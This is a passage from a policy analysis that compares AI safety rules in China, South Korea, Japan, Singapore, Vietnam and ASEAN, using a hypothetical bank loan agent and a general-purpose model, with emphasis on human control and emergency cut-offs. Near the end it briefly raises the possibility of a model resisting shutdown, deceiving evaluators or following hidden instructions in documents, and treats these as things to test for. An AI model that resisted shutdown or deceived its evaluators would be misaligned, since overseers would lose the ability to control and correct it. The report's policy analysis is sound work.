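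The next day Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced a partnership with ASEAN on AI safety and security to deal with new dangers from the technology's rapid development. Sputnik Việt Nam's *ASEAN* (2026), a report by a Russian state outlet, gives no budget, project list or timetable for the partnership. Japan evidently wants reliable suppliers and closer ties as well as safer AI, since Takaichi also promoted joint AI development and a digital corridor linked to Japan's policy for a free and open Indo-Pacific, and warned about export restrictions and disrupted trade.

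Japan's AI Safety Institute already publishes methods for checking whether a person can step in when an AI agent goes wrong, and ASEAN's guides lack such methods. It would be more useful for Japanese experts to help officials in Hanoi or Manila run those checks on a local hospital's agent than for the partners to issue another declaration.

### China's world body and the APEC texts

China offers cooperation on a larger scale. At the 2025 summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, President Xi Jinping proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (Business Recorder, 2025). At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China also promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. This offer is more concrete than any Japan or Australia has made public, and it would help governments with few specialists. After visiting China that month, Satvinder Singh,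 an ASEAN deputy secretary-general, told Chinese state television that he admired the country's use of AI in public services, farming, schools and health care.

China wants a larger role in writing the world's AI rules. Geopolitechs expects the new body to represent China and its allies, including at the United Nations, while the CAC keeps its own system at home. Members would therefore not have to copy China's content rules, but the body could give China's methods for testing and grading AI more influence abroad.

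APEC is unusual because its members include China, the United States and most governments in East and Southeast Asia. They agreed on the *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026) in Chengdu on 24 July. The statement's strongest wording on safety is "We encourage AI development that prioritizes security". It also encourages members to "consider policies that address risks".

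Neither sentence creates a duty. A government that considered such policies and rejected them would still have complied with the statement. The English and Chinese versions can also be read differently. The English version uses "security", while the Chinese uses *anquan*, which can equally mean "safety". An American official could take the sentence to be about cyberattacks, while a Chinese official could apply it to loss of control or to political content.

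The leaders' Shenzhen Outlook of 19 November is no firmer. It describes APEC's principles as "voluntary, non-binding and consensus-building" (APEC, 2026). Its passages on technology encourage members to address data breaches, online scams and malicious misuse, and support "human-centric innovation", but they don't mention stopping or correcting an AI system. The leaders also adopted a separate *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (Xinhua, 2026), whose title suggests that growth was the main concern.

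### Do rival partners pull the rules apart?

The rivalry between the United States and China has so far concerned supply more than safety. On 16 November, two days before the Shenzhen summit opened, the United States tightened its limits on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips through data centres abroad, as AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026) reported. Australia and Japan had just signed an American-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains, which China now dominates. A Southeast Asian country could face pressure over whose chips and networks it uses, even if both sides endorse the same sentence about human control.

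There is little sign that outside partners have led countries to adopt conflicting safety duties. Vietnam borrowed much of its law from the EU and added its own rules on digital sovereignty, while Malaysia has objections from American companies to consider as it drafts its bill. The November offers are too vague to conflict with the law or the bill. ASEAN members can accept Chinese training, Japanese testing methods and Australian advice at the same time, which is probably sensible for a government with few specialists.

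A split could start to matter when buyers compare test results. Suppose a hospital in Jakarta is choosing between a Chinese chatbot and an American one. The Chinese supplier has results from its filing at home, which focus heavily on content, while the American supplier has results based on the network's guide. The scores measure different things, and neither set covers how the chatbot handles a patient's questions in Indonesian. A crosswalk could match the headings of the two reports, but somebody in Indonesia would still have to run both chatbots through the same test.

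## Two AI systems under each set of rules

To compare countries' duties properly, a company has to apply each set of rules to the same product. Two hypothetical products show most of the range of those duties.

A software company sells the loan agent to banks under its own brand. The agent reads applications, approves or rejects them, and pays out loans of up to 80 million dong (about US$3,000) or the local equivalent at any hour. Nobody approves individual loans, but the bank's staff watch the agent's activity on a screen.

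A large foreign developer trained the general-purpose model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, twice South Korea's threshold and twenty times the EU's. The developer offers the model to the public as a chatbot and to businesses for building products.

In both tables, "Advised" marks voluntary guidance. "General law" means rules on contracts, negligence, data and so on that apply with or without AI.

### The loan agent

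| | China | South Korea | Japan | Singapore | Vietnam | ASEAN guides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty | Advised: use in finance. Binding content rules if applicants can chat with it | Lending with no person in the final decision | Advised: any business use | Advised: any use of an agent | Automated lending decisions of 50 million dong or more | Advised: severity and probability of harm |
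| Before release | Advised: grade the risk and test | Check its status, manage risks, prepare explanations, notify users | Advised: test and reduce risks | Advised: limit permissions, test its actions | Classify, notify the ministry, pass a conformity assessment | Advised: assess and test |
| Human control | Advised: a person reviews every operation involving funds | Human oversight | Advised: "consider" timely intervention | Advised: approval before payments | Continuous monitoring and power to intervene | Advised: in or over the loop |
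| Who must be able to stop it | Advised: the bank | The operator's supervisor; an emergency stop is only recommended | Advised: the bank, as necessary | Advised: the bank | The bank's supervisors, with an emergency cut-off | Advised: the bank |
| After an incident | Advised: classify and respond | No incident report under the high-impact duties | Cooperate with any inquiry | Advised: halt and review | Report within 72 hours or five working days | Advised: record and correct errors |
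| Who answers for harm | General law | General law | Developer, provider or user, under general law | The bank, under general law | The bank first | No rule |
| Penalty | None under the framework | Up to 30 million won; possible suspension | None; possible naming | None under the framework; large fines for data breaches | Possible suspension; fines not settled | None |

Vietnam's column is the strictest, and much of its detail comes from the central bank. The AI law leaves safety requirements for each sector to the responsible ministry or agency. The State Bank of Vietnam used that power in Circular 53/2026, in force since 15 November, which Tuoi Tre News' *AI transactions exceeding $3,800 classified as high-risk in Vietnam* (2026) summarises. The circular sets the amounts that the national high-risk list had left open:

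| Automated action | High-risk threshold |
|---|---|
| Lending decision | 50 million dong (US$1,900) or more |
| Payment for an individual | Over 10 million dong (US$380) at once, or 20 million in a day |
| Payment for an organisation | Over 50 million dong at once, or 100 million in a day |

The loan agent reaches the lending threshold when it decides on a loan of 60 million dong. A loan of 40 million doesn't reach that threshold, but it is four times the threshold for an individual's payment. Whether the payment threshold applies depends on how the State Bank classifies the payout. VnExpress' *Ngân hàng phải giám sát liên tục với hệ thống AI* (2026) describes the payment threshold as covering customers' own payments, which suggests that it doesn't cover a bank paying out a loan. A careful bank would ask the State Bank before relying on this interpretation.

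The circular also requires banks to have people who can override, adjust or suspend the system's decisions. According to VnExpress, these supervisors must be able to trigger an emergency cut-off that stops or isolates the AI. After a serious incident, the bank must use the cut-off and switch to manual operation where necessary. No other regime in the table has a binding rule that requires a stop mechanism as explicitly.

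The circular also protects customers. Vietnam's AI law gives a rejected applicant no express right to a human review of the decision, but the circular requires a bank to arrange one when a customer complains about an automated decision. Before AI can make payments for a customer, the customer must sign an agreement that sets limits, and can end it at any time. For example, a borrower can switch off automatic repayments without waiting for the bank to find a fault.

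Under the national list, finance systems that were running before 15 August 2026 have until September 2027 to comply. Under the circular, banks' existing systems have only until 1 March 2027 to meet its separate requirements. If the bank bought the loan agent in July 2026, it may need a working cut-off six months before the agent has to pass its conformity assessment. That order is sensible, although it may be a coincidence of two agencies setting their own deadlines.

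If the agent wrongly harms a borrower, the bank can't cite the system's autonomy or a supplier's results to reduce its responsibility, unless the law allows an exemption. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes the duty to pay even after following every rule as strict liability. This duty doesn't apply if victims cause the harm entirely through their own intentional fault, or if the harm results from an event such as a natural disaster. If a criminal hijacks the agent and takes out loans in other people's names, the criminal is liable. The bank or the software company shares that liability if it was at fault for letting the criminal in.

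South Korea's column leaves open whether the bank is an operator with its own duties or only a "user" of the software company's product. Lee (2025), in *S. Korea*, reported a backlash against the draft decree, including the complaint that it would treat banks using AI for lending as users without duties. After the Act took effect, ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026) reported criticism that it was still unclear who has which duties, and that victims lack a proper procedure when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident.

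The answer matters most for human oversight. If the bank is only a user, the duty to supervise the loan agent falls on the software company, whose staff aren't at the bank and may not see its transactions. The company could build a stop button but would have to rely on the bank's staff to press it. A contract could fix this, but only if both sides notice the problem before something goes wrong.

China's advice is the strictest, but it has very little legal force. The June 2026 guide to assistant agents recommends human review of every payment, which rules out the loan agent as designed. A Chinese bank could ignore this recommendation without breaking any AI rule, though its financial regulator might well object.

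Singapore's rules look lenient in every row of the table except the last. The bank faces no penalty for ignoring IMDA's advice on checkpoints, but it faces a large data protection fine if its loan agent leaks applicants' records. An agent that rejects good applicants without leaking their records may never expose the bank to that fine.

### The general-purpose model

| | China | South Korea | Japan | Singapore | Vietnam | ASEAN guides |
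|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty | A public service that could influence opinion | Compute, cutting-edge technology and a broad, serious effect on rights | Advised: developing or providing AI | Advised: any generative model | Risk of misleading people (medium-risk) | Advised: commercial use |
| Before release | Content tests, security assessment, filing | Assess and reduce risks; notices and labels | Advised: safety evaluation | Advised: independent testing | Classify, notify the ministry, mark output | Advised: assess and test |
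| Human control | Advised: at critical stages | Risk management over the model's life | Advised: "as necessary" | Advised: mostly for deployers | A general principle of human oversight | Advised: depends on the use |
| Who must be able to stop it | Advised: developer and provider | The operator, in draft guidelines | Advised: developer and provider | No one named | Developer and provider, after a serious incident | No one named |
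| After an incident | For illegal content: remove it, correct the model, report | Respond and report; seven days for serious incidents in the draft | Cooperate with any inquiry | Advised: report incidents | Report within 72 hours or five working days | No reporting system yet |
| Who answers for harm | General law | General law | General law | General law | General law, unless the use is high-risk | No rule |
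| Penalty | Under existing laws | Up to 30 million won | None; possible naming | None under the framework | Possible suspension or recall; fines not settled | None |

Vietnam treats the general-purpose model much like any chatbot. The model itself is not on the high-risk list, so it would probably count as medium-risk because people might mistake it or its output for something human. A flower shop's customer service bot could fall into the same category. Officials monitor medium-risk systems through reports, random checks or assessments by independent organisations. The rules set no special duties for a model based on its abilities.

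South Korea is the only one of these jurisdictions where training compute matters, and even there the safety duties may not apply to the developer. At the end of 2026, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs might be well behind the best models, and the ministry may no longer consider it cutting-edge. The developer would then mainly have to provide notices and labels, even though a rival's release of a stronger model does not make the public any safer.

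In China, the developer's hardest task is the filing, which includes tests of the chatbot's answers. These tests provide little evidence about whether anyone can stop the model.

The rules in the table are weakest on stopping the model. Only South Korea's draft guidelines cover interrupting or rolling back a troublesome release in any detail. Vietnam requires developers and providers to suspend or recall a system only as one way of dealing with a serious incident. How easily a model can be stopped also depends on how the developer releases it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can turn it off for everyone at once, but if it publishes the weights, others can keep running their copies and a recall order would achieve little.

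A government outside the region may have more power over the model than any regulator within it. Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, reports that the United States placed an export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June. Ha Jung-woo, a senior adviser on South Korea's AI strategy, warned that such controls could return at any time. They can deprive a hospital of a model it depends on, for reasons unrelated to whether the model is safe there.

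### When the bank's agent runs on the general-purpose model

The two products may well be connected, since a software company would probably build its loan agent on another company's general-purpose model. Suppose a flaw in that model makes the agent treat any document with an official-looking stamp as genuine. The agent then lends to hundreds of fraudsters, some of them using stolen identities.

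In Vietnam, if the bank followed the rules, it has to compensate the identity theft victims first and can then ask the software company or the model's developer to reimburse it. The bank's staff can stop the agent, but neither they nor the software company can repair the model. The same flaw may be in a hundred other products, whose owners will each have to discover it.

In South Korea, the software company takes on the developer's duties for high-impact AI because it turned the model into a lending tool. The model's developer has its own duties only if the model falls under the high-performance track. Otherwise, the model's developer has the fewest legal reasons to look for the flaw, even though it is best able to find and fix it.

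The software company can partly protect itself by contract, for example by requiring the developer to report known flaws, but a small company has little bargaining power against a large developer.

### Where the duties overlap

Every regime calls for more care where the risk is higher. Each also calls for a person or organisation to be responsible for the system, some form of testing before release, and records that someone can check later.

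The rules for the loan agent agree on some useful details. South Korean operators must publish the name of the person who supervises a high-impact system, and Singapore's IMDA advises tying each agent's identity to a person or department. Vietnam's conformity assessment and Singapore's testing advice both cover human oversight as well as accuracy. Records are the easiest requirement to share, because a log of who approved which loan, and when, means the same thing in South Korea and Vietnam.

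The regimes agree on less about the general-purpose model. A developer can name a responsible person, write a risk assessment and keep logs, and still not know whether the model would resist being shut down. None of the regimes sets a passing standard for shutdown resistance. Japan's AI Safety Institute comes closest with its voluntary tests of whether people can observe and control an agent.

### Where they part

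Differences in what triggers each country's duties cause the most practical trouble. Vietnam and South Korea attach their strictest duties to particular uses, and South Korea also bases some duties on training compute. China's depend mainly on whether a service is offered to the public. A developer that releases the general-purpose model only to researchers would probably avoid the Chinese filing, but could still have safety duties in South Korea if it supplied the model there. A Chinese bank that uses the loan agent only internally may have to do little, while the same agent may need a full assessment in Vietnam.

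Singapore's advice on approval before payments is more detailed than South Korea's general duty of human oversight, and IMDA can revise it within months. But unlike South Korea's duty, the advice is not legally binding, so a bank that finds it too expensive can stop following it.

The two systems also raise different control problems. Rules about the loan agent mostly cover decisions, such as who checks a refusal or holds back a payment. For the general-purpose model, the harder question is whether anyone can still direct it, which even excellent reviewers at a bank cannot answer by reviewing more loans. China's framework and South Korea's safety duties deal with loss of control, while Vietnam's law has only a broad principle and ASEAN lists the subject among future concerns.

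China's content rules create a difference that better engineering can't remove. A developer can improve a stop function for every country at once, but it can't give one answer about Chinese political history that both passes the filing in China and satisfies users elsewhere who want an accurate account. It will probably need a separate version for China, which will need its own tests and may have its own faults.

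### One package for most of the region

A company selling the loan agent across the region could prepare one set of measures and adjust it for each country:

1. Write one file on the system's purpose, data, users, risks and safeguards, and state who is the developer, provider and deployer.
2. Name a supervisor at the bank with the authority and training to stop the agent.
3. Hold larger payments until a credit officer has independently approved them.
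4. Build an emergency cut-off outside the agent's control, and test it while the agent is working.
5. Test the agent before release in the languages customers use, including for bias and hidden instructions in documents.
6. Tell applicants that AI is involved, and let a person review a disputed decision.
7. Keep logs for at least five years, and be ready to report a serious incident within 72 hours.

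A company can reuse much of the file. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, a data protection impact assessment can replace the risk classification file or form part of it under Vietnam's decree, and officials recognise equivalent international documentation standards. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 may therefore already have some of the necessary papers. Vietnam's law also encourages mutual recognition of conformity assessments with other countries, but a company would be unwise to assume that its foreign certificate counts before an agreement exists.

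If the credit officer really decides each loan, the third measure may spare the agent the strictest duties in both Vietnam and South Korea. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) shows that both banking entries on Vietnam's high-risk list cover only actions that no person has approved, so human approval of payments may have the same effect there. The company should still keep the other measures, because the officer may soon start approving everything.

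The package still lacks a Chinese filing, Vietnam's identification code and a representative in South Korea, which good engineering alone doesn't provide. It also may not satisfy rules on where data or computing must be located. One incident can require several reports, not only the one due within 72 hours, because Vietnam expects companies to meet its cybersecurity, data protection and sector reporting rules as well as the AI law's.

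The developer of the general-purpose model would need to do more. It should measure its training compute, plan how to withdraw a release, and test whether the model deceives evaluators or works around a shutdown. The last step matters most for loss of control, and it is the one that no regime in the region clearly requires.

### Do domestic developers explain the differences?

One explanation is that governments write rules to suit the AI companies they have or hope to have. South Korea's case gives this some support. When the ministry proposed its compute threshold in September 2025, no Korean model reached it, so local developers could keep growing without the safety duties, as the government badly wants them to. Ha said South Korea must keep building its own AI, according to Nam, and wanted a review of whether the national project to build foundation models can still narrow the gap with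 the leaders.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* finds the Act's enforcement moderate compared with the EU's and notes the Act's generous public support for AI development. Both would make sense for a government trying to promote its AI industry, but they don't prove that domestic companies caused the mild enforcement, because foreign companies benefit from it too.

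Protecting domestic industry explains the differences between countries less well. Japan also wants strong domestic developers, and has almost no binding duties. China has more large models than any of its neighbours, yet its filing procedure is the most demanding in the region. Because that procedure slows down every Chinese chatbot, political control over content explains the CAC's choice much better than protecting domestic industry does. Vietnam's best-known local models are small, so most duties for powerful general-purpose models would have fallen on foreigners, yet Vietnam dropped those duties from its bill.

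### Is it state capacity?

A government's capacity to enforce rules evidently doesn't determine whether it has an AI law. Singapore and Japan prefer voluntary guidance, although their very capable administrations could enforce binding rules. Vietnam passed a demanding law before its notification portal was ready.

A regulator's experience in a sector helps explain where a law becomes specific. Vietnam's science ministry had to build a new system of assessments for every sector. The State Bank already supervised banks and knew how payment limits and complaints work, and it issued exact amounts, caps and procedures within five months of the high-risk list. Singapore's financial regulator has a similar advantage over IMDA. If this pattern continues, the loan agent will come under effective supervision long before the general-purpose model does.

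Regional cooperation may follow the same route. In April 2026, ASEAN's central bank governors and the heads of financial institutions discussed a common framework for AI in finance, according to the State Bank of Vietnam's *Deputy Governor Nguyen Ngoc Canh attends Dialogue Session* (2026). Central banks can check a lender's systems, unlike the banking associations working on their own baseline, but discussing a framework is still far from agreeing on a common rule.

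Penalties are a weaker point. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's Draft AI Law* noted during the drafting that fines would need a separate decree. A draft decree for the wider digital technology industry would cap fines for organisations at 200 million dong (about US$7,600), according to index.vn's *Draft regulation proposes maximum administrative fines of up to 200 million VND*. It would also let authorities suspend operations for up to 24 months. If officials applied similar limits to AI, the threat of suspension would deter a bank far more than the fine, but officials would need enough evidence and confidence to order a suspension.

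### Do trade and security ties do better?

Vietnam is a clear case of borrowing from abroad, since both Rajah & Tann Asia and VietnamPlus recognise the EU's influence on its rules. The United States, Vietnam's largest export market, has no comparable federal AI law, which weakens the explanation that Vietnam borrowed to help exporters by matching the rules in their markets. Vietnamese drafters may simply have copied a complete text that was available because this took less work than writing their own.

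South Korea's Act fits less well with the idea that the EU sets the pattern. *Korea's New AI Law*, an analysis by the trade policy think tank ECIPE, rejects the view that the Act derives from EU law. The Act's later history supports ECIPE. *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (2026), a law review article, describes how the ministry adjusted the Act through its own rules as controversy grew, including on the question of who has to protect whom. Drafters can borrow a risk category from abroad, but local debate then determines which banks it covers.

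Control over supply is the one thing that security ties explain well. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reports that fears of losing access to foreign models accelerated South Korea's push to control the systems that defend its critical infrastructure. China has had similar fears about American equipment for over a decade, and Vietnam requires certain applications to run on national infrastructure. South Korea is an American ally and China is America's main rival, so both allies and rivals of the United States can want independence from foreign technology.

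None of this explains why Vietnamese banks need an emergency cut-off and Japanese ones don't. Published comparisons, such as those by ECIPE and Rajah & Tann Asia, mostly compare one Asian law with the EU's, which helps trace borrowed clauses but can't show why neighbouring countries differ. With so few countries, several explanations will always fit. The most convincing combination is that governments borrow much of their vocabulary from foreign rules, add rules on supply because of security worries, and rely on existing regulators to decide how concrete the duties become. Domestic developers probably also affect how strict a government is willing to be, making some governments stricter and others more lenient.

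### Is the agreement only a matter of words?

Every government here can endorse human control without giving anything up, so a sceptic can reasonably ask whether the shared principle means anything. One test is whether an engineer who took it seriously in each country would build the same system.

For the loan agent, the answer is largely yes. An engineer would hold a large payment until a credit officer had examined it. This satisfies the Chinese guide's call for human review and Singapore's advice on irreversible actions, fits ASEAN's human-in-the-loop approach, and can take the agent out of the strictest category in both Vietnam and South Korea. Governments with very different political systems thus largely agree in practice on where a person should be involved, although Vietnam and South Korea do not legally require the check and let a bank automate the decision if it accepts heavier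 duties.

For the general-purpose model, the six sets of rules use similar words, but there is no agreed test to give those words a common meaning. An engineer could read all six and still not know how many times to test a shutdown command, under what conditions, or what result is good enough to release the model. China and South Korea at least treat loss of control as a subject for risk management.

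Even for lending, where the written rules agree, how they work in practice needs checking. A manager at a state-owned Vietnamese bank told VnExpress that people still take part in payments at most banks and that staff at the manager's own bank still check loans, so few lenders have had to depend on the new cut-off. From March 2027, an inspector could ask a bank to trigger the cut-off on an ordinary working day and time how long payments take to stop.
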